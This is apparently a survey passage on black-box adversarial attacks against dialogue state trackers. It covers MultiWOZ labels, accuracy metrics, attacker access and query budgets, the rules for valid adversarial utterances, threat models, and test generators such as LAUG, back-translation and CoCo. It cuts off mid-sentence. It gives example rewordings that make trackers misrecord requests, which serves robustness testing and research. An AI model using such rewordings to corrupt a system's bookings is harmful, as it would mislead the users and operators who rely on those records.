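# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Dialogue State Trackers

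## What a dialogue state tracker does and how it goes wrong

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person do something through conversation, such as book a table or find a train. One of its components, the dialogue state tracker, records what the user wants as a set of slots and values. A slot is a category such as restaurant price range or hotel area, and its value might be cheap or north. All the slots and values recorded at a given turn make up the belief state.

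Trackers make mistakes, and researchers have found ways to provoke them. An adversarial attack on a tracker rewords what the user says so that a person would still understand the same request but the tracker records a different one. The attack is black-box if the attacker cannot look inside the tracker and uses at most its outputs.

### One booking, turn by turn

*Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reprints a conversation in which a user wants dinner and a train. The table paraphrases the user's requests and lists what a correct tracker adds to the dialogue state at each turn.

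| Turn | The user's request | Entries added to the belief state | Slots filled so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nice restaurant | none | 0 |
| 2 | Indian food | restaurant food = indian | 1 |
| 3 | Any part of town, but expensive | restaurant area = don't care; restaurant price range = expensive | 3 |
| 4 | A table for six on Saturday at 17:30, at the place the system has just suggested; also a train "for the same", from Leicester to Cambridge | restaurant name = curry garden, people = 6, day = saturday, time = 17:30; train departure = leicester, destination = cambridge, day = saturday, people = 6 | 11 |
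| 5 | Arrival by 13:45 | train arrive by = 13:45 | 12 |

A sixth turn, the goodbye, adds nothing to the state. The state is cumulative, so at turn 5 the tracker has to output all twelve entries, including the Indian food from turn 2. Turn 4 is the hardest because the user never says "Curry Garden" and only agrees when the system proposes it. The user also never states the train's day or party size, so the tracker has to carry them over from the restaurant booking.

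Kim and colleagues ran SOM-DST, a tracker from 2020, on this conversation. At turn 1 it recorded "expensive", apparently because the user said "nice". This happened to become correct two turns later, when the user asked for an expensive place. At turn 4 the tracker made three errors that it never corrected: it recorded the wrong days for the table (Sunday) and the train (Tuesday), and it left out the number of train passengers.

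Such errors matter because the rest of the system relies on the tracker's record. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design. The system uses the belief state to call outside software such as a booking database, a second module decides what to do next, and a third puts that decision into words. If the tracker has wrongly recorded Sunday, a live system would search for a table on Sunday, accept or refuse the booking according to Sunday's availability, and confirm the wrong day. A live user might notice the mistake and object, but researchers test trackers on finished transcripts, where the user's next line is already written, so an error lasts until the tracker happens to correct it.

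### Three ways to find a value

Three trackers from 2019 and 2020 became common targets for robustness tests. They differ in where a value comes from.

TripPy copies. As Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues (2020), in *TripPy*, describe it, the tracker first passes the latest turn and the earlier conversation through BERT, a masked language model, meaning a model trained to fill in blanked-out words from their context. For every slot a small classifier, the slot gate, then picks one of five labels. Two of these need no copying: either the turn gives the slot no value, or the user does not care. The other three each point to a source:

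- the user's own words, from which the tracker lifts a span by predicting where it starts and ends ("indian" at turn 2);
- a value the system has just offered (Curry Garden at turn 4);
- a value already in another slot (the train's Saturday, from the restaurant's).

For yes-or-no slots such as hotel parking, the gate predicts the answer directly, without copying. A fixed rule then updates the state by replacing a slot's old value if the tracker has found a new one and keeping the old value otherwise. A wrong value therefore stays until the tracker finds another for the same slot, which is one reason errors persist.

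TRADE, the work of Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, writes each value word by word. It runs its generator separately for each of 30 slots, and at every step it mixes two probability distributions over the next word:

$$P^{\text{final}} = p^{\text{gen}} \, P^{\text{vocab}} + (1 - p^{\text{gen}}) \, P^{\text{history}}$$

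TRADE chooses each word of a slot's value by combining two probability distributions, one over the model's vocabulary and one over the words of the conversation. At each step, the network computes the weight $p^{\text{gen}}$, a number between 0 and 1, for the vocabulary distribution. When the weight is high, TRADE can produce a word that nobody has used, but when it is low, TRADE in effect points back to a word in the conversation, which is why engineers call this kind of model a pointer network. A slot gate determines whether TRADE keeps the generated value or enters "not mentioned" or "does not care" instead.

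Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, replaced slot-by-slot tracking with a single language model, SimpleTOD. It is a version of GPT-2, which continues a text one word at a time, with further training on dialogues. SimpleTOD reads the conversation and writes the whole belief state as a line of text, in which each entry gives a domain, a slot and a value ("restaurant food indian"). After a database search, the same model writes the system's next action and a reply with gaps, which the system fills from the belief state and the search results. Because SimpleTOD writes the belief state anew at each turn, it can correct an earlier error once later turns make the request clearer, as Hosseini-Asl and colleagues saw in some conversations. For the same reason, it can also lose an entry it had right.

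A tracker that writes names freely can invent a restaurant, which a tracker that only copies names cannot do. *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) measured this on a tracker in the style of SimpleTOD but built on a different language model, BART. On ordinary test conversations, about 95% of the names it produced appeared somewhere in the dialogue. The figure fell to about 75% when the researchers scrambled the letters of the names so that the model could not have seen them in training. For TripPy, which copies names, it was 100% in both tests.

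### MultiWOZ and its labels

Nearly all of this work uses MultiWOZ, a dataset of over 10,000 written conversations, mostly about visiting Cambridge. Its makers paired crowdworkers and gave one of them a goal, such as booking a hotel and a taxi to it. The other, the "wizard", played the system, searched a real database and recorded the belief state along the way. The usual setup keeps five domains (restaurant, hotel, attraction, train and taxi) and 30 slots. The papers call these slots domain-slot pairs because they count "area" for a hotel and "area" for a restaurant separately. The test set has 999 conversations and 7,368 turns.

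The wizards typed some values as free text while keeping up a conversation, and they made many mistakes. For version 2.1, which most of the attack studies use, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) report in *MultiWOZ 2.1* that they changed over 32% of the state annotations across 40% of the turns. Zang and colleagues found remaining errors in 17.3% of utterances. In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) altered the labels at 41% of turns in the validation and test conversations. That figure overstates the problem because labels accumulate from turn to turn, as belief states do, so one wrong entry carries into every turn after it. The corrections changed about 1.5 of the 30 slots at each affected turn.

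A tracker cannot be expected to reproduce these labeling errors. One user asks for a train leaving after 10:00, but the labeled time is 10:15. Another asks for Italian or Indian food, and the label includes only Indian. A third only mentions planning a trip to Cambridge, but is labeled as not caring whether the hotel has internet. Some cases have no clear correct label. Ye and colleagues cite a user who says a hotel "does not need to have internet though", which could mean that the user wants no internet or does not mind.

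### Scoring a tracker

Slot accuracy is the share of individual slots whose value is right, counting an empty slot as right when it should be empty. With $T$ slots in all, $M$ slots that the tracker missed or filled with the wrong value, and $W$ slots that it filled when they should have stayed empty, slot accuracy at one turn is

$$\frac{T - M - W}{T}.$$

Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns in which every slot is right. One wrong slot makes the whole turn count as zero.

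Slot accuracy and joint goal accuracy can differ widely for the same mistake. In a seven-turn conversation, close to the MultiWOZ average, a tracker might make one error at turn 2 and never correct it. All 30 slots are right at turn 1 and 29 are right at each of the other six turns, so slot accuracy is 204 out of 210, or 97.1%. Only turn 1 has every slot right, so joint goal accuracy is one in seven, or 14.3%. If the tracker made the same error at turn 7 instead, slot accuracy would be 99.5% and joint goal accuracy 85.7%.

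Slot accuracy is high mainly because most slots are empty most of the time. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, calculated that a tracker that never records anything would score about 81% on MultiWOZ 2.1. In a conversation shown by Kim and colleagues, SOM-DST recorded Nusha, an attraction, as a restaurant and never entered it in the right slot. Slot accuracy stayed between 93% and 97%, even though the full state was wrong at every turn. The measure can also rank the worse tracker higher. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, an older tracker called GCE beat TRADE on slot accuracy, 98.4% to 96.9%, but got the whole state right at only 36.3% of turns, compared with 48.6% for TRADE.

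Joint goal accuracy is the field's main metric, but it can have the opposite fault of penalising too much, according to the survey *Do you follow me?* (2022), since one early error causes every later turn to be marked wrong. SOM-DST ended 642 of the 999 test conversations with a wrong state, and Kim and colleagues found that the first error mostly occurred near the beginning. Dey and colleagues proposed giving partial credit to a turn whose only errors come from earlier turns, with more credit the further back the error lies. Their version agreed slightly better with human ratings than joint goal accuracy did (a correlation of 0.37 against 0.33, from 11 raters and 100 conversations). Joint goal accuracy remained the standard, and it is also the better guide to whether a booking will succeed, since one wrong day is enough to ruin it.

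Label errors feed into these scores as well. Ye and colleagues tested the three trackers on the 2.1 labels and again on their own corrected ones:

| Tracker | Slot accuracy, 2.1 labels | Joint goal accuracy, 2.1 labels | Joint goal accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 97.5% | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| SimpleTOD | 96.8% | 51.8% | 57.2% |
| TRADE | 96.6% | 45.6% | 55.1% |

So a fair share of what looks like tracker error on version 2.1 is label error. Scores also depend on how researchers clean up labels and outputs before comparing them. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) reports 61.3% for TripPy with SimpleTOD's clean-up rules and 55.0% with TripPy's own. Because the rules alone can change a score by about six points, anyone measuring the damage from an attack has to use the same ones before and after it.

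### What a good test score leaves out

Even with perfect labels, the MultiWOZ test set would be an easy exam in one respect. Its conversations come from the same collection effort as the training conversations, and they look alike. Li and colleagues checked seven slots that hold names and places. Between 95.6% and 99.5% of the values in the test set had already occurred in training:

| Slot | Test values also seen in training |
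|---|---|
| Taxi departure | 95.6% |
| Attraction name | 96.2% |
| Restaurant name | 96.8% |
| Hotel name | 98.4% |
| Train departure | 99.4% |
| Train destination | 99.4% |
| Taxi destination | 99.5% |

Some of this is natural, since a town has only so many hotels and a real booking service would see the same station names every day. But we learn little from the test about how a tracker handles a newly opened restaurant.

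Li and colleagues also looked at which restaurant slots appear in the same utterance as the number of people. In the training set, 38.8% of these pairings were with the day, 39.2% with the time, and only 2.1% with food. The test set percentages were nearly the same, at 36.9%, 37.7% and 1.6%. Users in MultiWOZ tend to choose a kind of restaurant first and give the booking details later. An ordinary request for a Chinese restaurant for eight people is therefore rare in both sets, and a tracker could handle it badly without lowering its benchmark score much. Li and colleagues built a generator of new test utterances to fill such gaps.

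A tracker with a higher accuracy score can still be less robust. In tests by Cho and colleagues, TripPy led the BART-based tracker by about ten points of joint goal accuracy on the original conversations. The BART-based tracker led when the researchers reworded the utterances and measured consistent joint goal accuracy, which counts only the turns a tracker gets entirely right both before and after the change.

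### An utterance that changes the answer

Rewording is the opening that an attacker uses. Dong, He and colleagues (2023), in *PromptAttack*, illustrate the idea with the sentence "I am looking for a cheap restaurant", for which the correct entry is restaurant price range = cheap. They give two altered versions:

| Utterance | Price range the tracker records |
|---|---|
| "I am looking for a cheap restaurant." | cheap |
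| "Can you give me the address of a cheap restaurant please?" | none |
| "Oh, I am looking for an uh, expensive, cheap restaurant." | expensive |

All three utterances contain the word "cheap". The two altered versions are adversarial utterances because each should leave the correct belief state unchanged but makes the tracker err. If $f$ is the tracker, $u$ the original utterance in its conversation and $B$ the correct belief state, the attacker looks for a new utterance $u'$ for which $B$ is still correct but $f(u') \neq B$. Dong and colleagues also require $u'$ to be fluent and to keep the words that express the slots and values.

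The first altered version is more convincing because it only adds a request for an address, and no reader would doubt the price range. The second adds a conflicting price. It sounds like the user is correcting a slip of the tongue, but a careful human assistant might well ask which price the user meant, so a tracker's error there is more excusable.

The two errors would also affect the database search differently. If the tracker records no price, the search returns restaurants at every price, including cheap ones, and the system may ask about the budget. If the tracker records "expensive", the search leaves out every restaurant the user wanted.

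## Setting the rules: what the attacker sees and what must not change

An adversarial utterance $u'$ keeps the correct belief state $B$ unchanged but makes the tracker $f$ output a different one. This definition doesn't specify how much of the tracker the attacker may see while searching for $u'$, or what conditions $u'$ must meet for $B$ to remain correct. Researchers who choose differently can get very different success rates against the same tracker.

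### Five levels of access

The table lists what an attacker might have access to. The gradients in the last two rows are calculated from a model's internal parameters and show how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the model's error.

| Access | What the attacker learns about the victim tracker | What the attacker can do with it | Black-box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing | Write utterances that tend to confuse trackers in general | Yes |
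| Predicted slots only | The belief state for each utterance submitted | Keep the versions that cause an error | Yes |
| Confidence scores | Also how probable the tracker found each value | See which changes bring an error closer | Yes |
| Gradients of a surrogate tracker | Nothing directly | Prepare utterances on the surrogate and hope they also work on the victim | Yes |
| Gradients of the victim | Everything | Calculate which change does the most damage | No, this is white-box |

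The table uses "black-box" broadly, as Suya, Suri and colleagues do in *SoK* (2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses the term more narrowly, for attackers who can submit inputs and see the resulting labels, and calls attackers who have no contact with the model "blind".

Attacks described as "black-box" can also differ in what the attacker sees. *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020) trains a program to find inputs that make a chatbot produce a chosen word or sentence, and describes the chatbot as a black box in both tasks. The program needs only the chatbot's replies to target a sentence, but to target a word it uses the probability that the chatbot gives that word at each step, which an ordinary user never sees. Dong and colleagues likewise describe PromptAttack as needing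 only the tracker's output, although two of its three versions tune their prompts on TripPy's training loss.

An attacker who can see the predicted slots has more information than a customer. A customer sees only the system's reply and has to guess from the restaurants it offers what the tracker recorded, whereas a developer can read the belief state directly.

An attack prepared on a surrogate works only to the extent that the surrogate resembles the victim, and much of that resemblance comes from training data. Most of the surrogate attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed assume that both models were trained on similar data, but real services often keep their data private. Tracker studies make the same assumption. For example, Dong and colleagues prepared utterances on TripPy and tested them on three other trackers, all trained on MultiWOZ 2.1. An attacker targeting a booking company's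 private tracker would not have its training data.

More access should never make an attack weaker, since the attacker can ignore the extra information, but in practice it sometimes does. Suya and colleagues adapted an attack to use the classifier's top confidence score, and it did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this pattern hardness inversion when it appears in a test of a defense, and they take it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. If a tracker seems safer against a better-informed attacker, that attacker's method was probably poor.

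### Why the number of queries matters

Each utterance the attacker submits to the victim is a query. According to Suya and colleagues, an attacker may have to limit the number of queries because the service may restrict their rate, they may cost money, and sending many looks suspicious.

An attack can require many queries. *Chat as Expected* first fed the chatbot 200,000 utterances to collect its replies. At the paper's settings, one failed search for a target sentence could then take over 10,000 more queries. Dong and colleagues concede that PromptAttack with discrete prompts, written in ordinary words, has to query the victim several times, which may be unrealistic in some settings.

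Attacking a live dialogue system takes extra steps that attacking an image classifier does not. For each attempt on turn 4 of the Curry Garden booking, an attacker would have to repeat the first three turns and hope that the system gave the same replies. A tester with a transcript only has to resubmit it with a new last line.

The number of queries also affects how to interpret a success rate. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, an attacker with one try per utterance would succeed 5% of the time. An attacker who could try twenty rewordings and keep any that worked would succeed 64% of the time, even though the tracker was equally fragile. A fair comparison therefore gives each attack the same access and the same number of tries. Suya and colleagues found that some claims that a new attack was superior no longer held once the older attack had the same access.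 Dong and colleagues, however, compare PromptAttack, which uses a tracker, with four methods that don't.

Low query counts in the laboratory may not carry over to real services either. Researchers had reported success rates above 95% against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services than research papers suggest.

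### What makes an utterance valid

If a new utterance calls for a different belief state, the tracker should record a different one. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, makes the general point that an adversarial text example loses its purpose if the correct output changes too. For a tracker, keeping the correct output unchanged means meeting four conditions.

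- **The correct values stay.** It is not enough to keep the words. "I would rather avoid a cheap restaurant" still contains "cheap".
- **No other value comes in.** "I am looking for a cheap Italian restaurant" keeps the price range but adds a type of food, so the old belief state is now incomplete. A contradictory value is worse because it puts the original one in doubt.
- **A person would read the same request.** This has to hold at least for everything the slots record.
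- **The utterance suits the dialogue so far.** "Yes, to Cambridge, and I would like to arrive by 20:45" is a sensible request for a train only if somebody has already mentioned trains.

The train example comes from *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced LAUG, a toolkit for altering test conversations. The toolkit's paraphraser takes into account whether the user is mentioning a domain for the first time, so that it leaves out the word "train" only where a real user might.

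Most generators try to preserve the meaning by leaving the words that name a value unchanged. This works for "cheap" but not for every slot. At turn 4 of the Curry Garden booking, the user asks for a train "for the same", and those words alone give the train's day and number of passengers. A generator that protects only "Saturday" and "six" could delete "for the same". Li and colleagues were more careful when they swapped values in MultiWOZ. They kept a value if the system had introduced it, because changing it could make the conversation incoherent. They also kept values that never appeared in words, such as "yes" for hotel parking, because changing those might make the label wrong.

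An altered sentence can differ slightly from the original request if the correct belief state stays the same. For example, Dong and colleagues' sentence asking for a cheap restaurant's address is valid even though it adds a question. Cho and colleagues similarly define a paraphrase as any change of wording that preserves the belief state.

Loose constraints can account for most of an attack's success. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier errs. For example, TextFooler changed a film's description from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they kept its search method but required closer synonyms, sentences closer in meaning to the originals and no new grammatical errors, the success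 rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

Morris and colleagues also argue that the right conditions depend on the attack's purpose. Grammar matters to someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker, but readers of a pirated document will tolerate obvious alterations. For trackers, the main distinction is between speech and typing, since an "uh" is ordinary in a voice assistant's input but odd in a typed chat.

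### Three hard cases

The first hard case is the second altered sentence in Dong and colleagues' illustration: "Oh, I am looking for an uh, expensive, cheap restaurant." The speaker doesn't clearly withdraw either price, so the sentence fails the condition that no other value comes in. It also illustrates the method poorly, since Dong and colleagues say they designed their prompt-based attacks to avoid introducing new slot values.

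Liu, Takanobu and colleagues give a similar sentence, "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge," in which the speaker names a second value but takes it back. People often correct themselves like this, and annotators accepted nearly all of the utterances with such disfluencies, so the sentence is valid and a tracker that records Liverpool has made a real mistake. The condition therefore has to forbid a rival value unless the user plainly retracts it. It still makes sense to score such sentences separately, since Dong and colleagues attribute the strength of this kind of test to the extra value, which makes it hard for the tracker to tell which one the user means.

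In the third case, LAUG changes "I want to go to Cambridge" to "I want to go to Liverpool" and changes the label to match. With the new label, the utterance is a valid test, but it is not adversarial in the sense used here because the correct destination has changed. Scoring it against the old label would count a correct tracker as fooled.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList that separates these two kinds of test. They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who often test a program by its inputs and outputs alone. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer and expects the same answer as before. In a directional test, the answer should change in a known way. For a tracker that gets the original utterance right, so that $f(u) = B$, the two requirements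 are

$$\text{invariance: } f(u') = B \qquad\qquad \text{directional: } f(u') = B',$$

where $B'$ is the old state with a known change, such as destination = liverpool in place of cambridge.

The same edit can serve as either kind of test, depending on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet sounds pleased or annoyed, but the output of Google's commercial sentiment service changed in 20.8% of cases in tests from late 2019. For a tracker, place names are often slot values, so swapping them is a directional test.

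A tracker needs both kinds of test because it can pass either one alone for bad reasons. A tracker that ignored the latest utterance would be unaffected by any rewording of it. One that copied the first city mentioned would handle the change from Cambridge to Liverpool but fail on "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". Real trackers show a milder form of this problem. On paraphrases, an invariance test, Cho and colleagues' BART-based tracker had a consistent joint goal accuracy of 43.0%, compared with 36.2% for TripPy. On the directional test with scrambled names, it scored 9.8% and TripPy scored 16.5%.

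PromptAttack tests for invariance failures, as do LAUG's paraphrases and disfluencies. LAUG's value replacement and the new requests that Li and colleagues generate are directional tests.

### Who would attack a tracker?

A tracker is an odd target because a user who garbles a restaurant request mostly harms themselves. Gilmer and colleagues discuss attackers who would gain from a machine's mistake, such as spammers who want to get past a filter and pirates who want to keep a stolen broadcast running. They argue that researchers with a security motive should name at least one real system with such an attacker and consider whether the attacker would prefer a simpler method. For example, someone trying to make a self-driving car miss a stop sign might knock the sign over instead of carefully altering it.

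Dong and colleagues point to the long history of spammers, trolls and other malicious users trying to undermine deployed systems. *Chat as Expected* gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline soon after its release because users had coaxed it into offensive replies. But the people who manipulated Tay got a public spectacle, whereas only the attacker would see a wrong price range. Someone who wants to hurt a restaurant doesn't need adversarial inputs either, since they can book a table in clear English and not turn up.

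Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must preserve the content of an input they are given from attackers who can submit anything. Tracker studies assume the first kind, but trolls are the second, since they have no reason to preserve anybody's request. The threat from trolls would justify testing a tracker with insults, nonsense and contradictory orders and measuring the resulting harm, such as false bookings, but it does not justify counting how often a polite rewording changes a slot.

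A troll would not need to reword anything either. They could submit ordinary inputs and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Against a tracker the wait would be short, because in tests by Cho and colleagues, TripPy failed to predict the full belief state correctly at about 38% of turns in the original conversations.

A third party could have a better motive. Gilmer and colleagues consider a voicemail or television advertisement with hidden audio that makes a voice assistant buy something. They add that this attack is interesting only if the device does not confirm the order aloud and a person who might grow suspicious is in the room. Even then, the attacker wants to plant a command and gains nothing if the device misreads the owner's own words. The usual rules may best fit a hypothetical customer who provokes a wrong booking to claim a refund, since the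 claim would depend on a person reading the transcript and finding the request clear.

Evidence from other fields also casts doubt on how realistic elaborate attacks are. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) cite abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

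Natural variation is a stronger reason to test trackers. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues want to know what happens when real users hesitate, misspell or phrase things in ways that the training data lacks. This justifies both invariance and directional tests, but the utterances should be about as common in the test as in real use. LAUG therefore takes the frequency of its filler words and corrections from Switchboard, a collection of recorded human conversations. Li and colleagues also say they want realistic conversations rather than deliberately adversarial ones. An attack that searches for the worst wording cannot serve this purpose by itself, because its success rate does not measure how often customers would use that wording.

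The search makes more sense for a developer who wants to find faults before release. When Ribeiro and colleagues had the team behind a commercial sentiment model try CheckList, the team found new, actionable bugs even though the model had already gone through extensive testing. In a separate study, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. A developer can use any level of access, including the victim's gradients, and doesn't have to avoid raising an operator's suspicion. Black-box methods are still convenient because the same test can run on a competitor's tracker or on one bought from a supplier.

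Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complain that research on text attacks mixes up security, evaluation and generating extra training data. These purposes call for different rules. The 2019 survey accepts ungrammatical examples only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. A developer looking for faults needs utterances whose correct belief state is beyond dispute, because otherwise they may waste time fixing a tracker that was right.

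## Test utterances made without consulting the tracker

A tester can find many of a tracker's faults without querying the tracker to write the test. A generator rewrites the test conversations beforehand, and the tester then runs the tracker on them once. The same rewritten conversations work for any tracker, and a tracker that handles the first rewording correctly is not given extra ones.

The generators below all start from this request for the train journey from the Curry Garden booking: "I'm leaving from Leicester and should arrive in Cambridge by 13:45." The correct entries are train departure = leicester, destination = cambridge and arrive by = 13:45.

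### LAUG's four methods

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues show what each method in their LAUG toolkit did to this request:

| Method | The request afterwards | Values LAUG counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | "I'm leaving from Leicester and in arrive should Cambridge by 06:54." | leicester, cambridge, 06:54 |
| Paraphrase | "Departing from Leicester and going to Cambridge. I need to arrive by 13:45." | leicester, cambridge, 13:45 |
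| Speech recognition | "I'm leaving from lester and should arrive in Cambridge by thirteen forty five." | lester, cambridge, thirteen forty five |
| Disfluency | "Well, you know," at the start, then "King's College, sorry, I mean Cambridge" | leicester, cambridge, 13:45 |

A program called SC-EDA makes the word edits. It replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random, making about one edit for every ten words. These edits leave slot values alone, but SC-EDA also carries out LAUG's value replacement, which turned 13:45 into 06:54.

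An edit can still change the request, for example by swapping "from" and "to" in "from Leicester to Cambridge". Word edits are an easy way to test how a tracker handles garbled typing, but they are a poor test of how it handles the different ways people phrase a request.

LAUG generates paraphrases with SC-GPT, a language model that writes a sentence from a dialogue act. A dialogue act is a structured description of what the speaker is doing, such as giving a train's departure, destination and arrival time. Because SC-GPT works from this description rather than the original sentence, it can change the wording completely. LAUG then looks for the slot values in the new sentence, restores any that SC-GPT altered, and discards sentences with missing or extra information.

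To imitate speech recognition errors, LAUG uses one program to read the request aloud and another, DeepSpeech2, to transcribe the recording. "Leicester" becomes "lester", and "for 3 people" can become "free people". LAUG changes the label to match, so a model is marked correct for finding "lester", although a live system would still have to work out that the user meant Leicester. If the transcript garbles a value beyond recognition, LAUG deletes it from the label, so the worst transcription errors don't lower the model's score.

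The last method adds four kinds of disfluency. Pauses insert "um" or "uh", repeats double a word, restarts put a false start such as "I just" at the front, and repairs give a wrong value and then correct it. A model trained on the Switchboard recordings predicts where a speaker would pause or repeat a word. Repairs are less natural because LAUG places them on slot values to mislead the model being tested. The wrong value can also be implausible, such as King's College in a request for a train, since it has no station.

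### Which changes did the most damage

Liu and colleagues tested five models that recognize dialogue acts in the user's latest utterance. These models are not trackers, since they don't keep a belief state from turn to turn. Their score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of recorded items that are right, with recall $R$, the share of correct items that the model recorded:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

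On the speech recognition version of the request, GPT-2 found the destination and the time but missed "lester". Its precision was 1 and its recall two thirds, so its F1 for this sentence was 0.8. A tracker that made the same mistake would score zero on the turn for joint goal accuracy, so a drop in F1 can't be converted into a drop in joint goal accuracy, or the reverse.

The table gives MultiWOZ results for BERT and for CopyNet, an older kind of model without pretraining. Neither had trained on altered utterances.

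| Test set | Words changed | Slot values changed | BERT, F1 | CopyNet, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| Word edits | 16.0% | 36.3% | 91.0 | 85.3 |
| Paraphrase | 74.4% | 13.3% | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Disfluency | 30.4% | 0.4% | 86.0 | 77.7 |
| Speech recognition | 14.5% | 40.8% | 82.4 | 71.1 |

The number of changed words does not reliably predict how much a tracker's score drops. Paraphrasing changed three quarters of the words and lowered BERT's score by about 5 points. Speech recognition changed the fewest words but the most slot values, and lowered the score by 11 points. The word edits in SC-EDA also changed many values, but they substituted other properly written values, which BERT could usually still find.

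Disfluency left nearly all the values intact, but repairs added conflicting ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the repairs, BERT's score on the disfluent test set rose from 86.0 to 91.1, so repairs caused about two thirds of the loss. Pauses lowered the score by about 2 points, and repeats and restarts had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues print four models' answers to the train request, and all four mishandled the repair. BERT and GPT-2 both gave "king's college" as the destination.

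These models date from 2020 or earlier, but disfluency still causes errors in newer ones. *Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that recent instruction-tuned language models lose accuracy on disfluent transcripts when they answer questions or translate. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tests speech-input models on disfluency at three levels of severity, and many handle the easy level but not the hard one. LAUG samples its disfluencies at the rate of ordinary conversation, so a developer whose customers include people who stutter should also test at higher rates.

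### A check with real speakers

Liu and colleagues also collected 240 spoken requests. They took 120 combinations of dialogue acts from the MultiWOZ test set and had people express each one aloud in two ways. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever background noise there was, and DeepSpeech2 transcribed the recordings.

BERT's F1 was 65.2 on these requests, compared with an average of 87.0 on LAUG's four test sets. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to real utterances that combine several difficulties, while LAUG tests each separately. A quarter of BERT's errors involved more than one difficulty. A good score on each of LAUG's test sets therefore does not guarantee that a voice system will work with customers.

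Unfamiliar wording contributed to 44% of BERT's errors on the real requests, more than speech characteristics (29%) or noise (25%). On the artificial test sets, however, paraphrases did less damage than disfluency or speech recognition errors. One likely reason is that SC-GPT was trained to paraphrase on MultiWOZ, so its sentences resemble the models' training data. The instruction to phrase everything in two ways may also have encouraged unusual wording in the real requests.

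Some of the failures were on ordinary sentences. BERT recorded nothing for "How much should I pay for the train ticket?", though this error would not affect a belief state, since the question fills no slot. When another speaker said "seventeen o'clock", BERT recorded only "seventeen", which could put a wrong time into a booking.

### Back-translation

Another way to paraphrase a sentence is to translate it into a second language and back, which Li and colleagues did with German. Their program makes $K$ German translations of the user's utterance $e$ and then $K$ English translations of each, which gives $K^2$ candidates. It ranks them by the sum of the log probabilities the translation models assign to the two steps, $\log p(g \mid e) + \log p(e' \mid g)$, where $g$ is the German sentence and $e'$ the new English one. The train request might come back as "I'm departing from Leicester and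 should be in Cambridge by 13:45."

The program accepts a candidate only if it still contains the slot values. This filter matters because translation often changes names. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025) found in *Speak & Spell* that one back-translation method changed 73% of the named entities in MultiWOZ conversations. A tester who scored such sentences against the old labels would mark many correct answers wrong.

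Back-translation lowered the joint goal accuracy of TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy by at most 2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that these trackers are quite robust to paraphrasing, but the drop may be small partly because the test was mild. Ranking by confidence favors safe, predictable rewordings, and if no candidate passes the filter, the program keeps the original utterance, which can't lower the score.

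TripPy did worse on the paraphrases that Cho and colleagues used in 2021. Back-translation is a useful quick first check because it needs only two public translation models. A tracker that fails it has a serious problem, but one that passes may still fail on the wording of real users.

### CoCo changes the request

CoCo, the generator that Li and colleagues built, produces a different request and a new label to go with it. It starts from the turn-level goal, meaning the slots and values that the user gives at this turn. For the train request these are the departure, the destination and the arrival time. The values in this walk-through are made up, but the steps are CoCo's:

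1. Drop a slot. CoCo removes the arrival time.
2. Change a value. It replaces Cambridge with Liverpool.
3. Add a slot. It adds a party of two. One dictionary determines which slots may go together, and another supplies the values.
4. Write the utterance. A small language model, T5, reads the new goal and the system's last reply, and writes several candidates. It does not see the user's original words.
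5. Remove candidates with missing values. "I need a train from Leicester to Liverpool" fails because it leaves out the two passengers.
6. Remove candidates with extra slots. "I need a train from Leicester to Liverpool for 2 people on Monday" fails because the goal has no day. A BERT classifier makes this check by predicting which slots the turn mentions.

The second filter is necessary because T5 was trained on MultiWOZ, where certain slots usually appear together. When the goal includes the number of people, T5 tends to add a booking time that isn't in the goal.

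Finally, CoCo works out the new belief state. If $B$ is the old belief state, $L$ the old turn-level goal and $L'$ the new one, CoCo removes $L$ from $B$ and then enters the values in $L'$:

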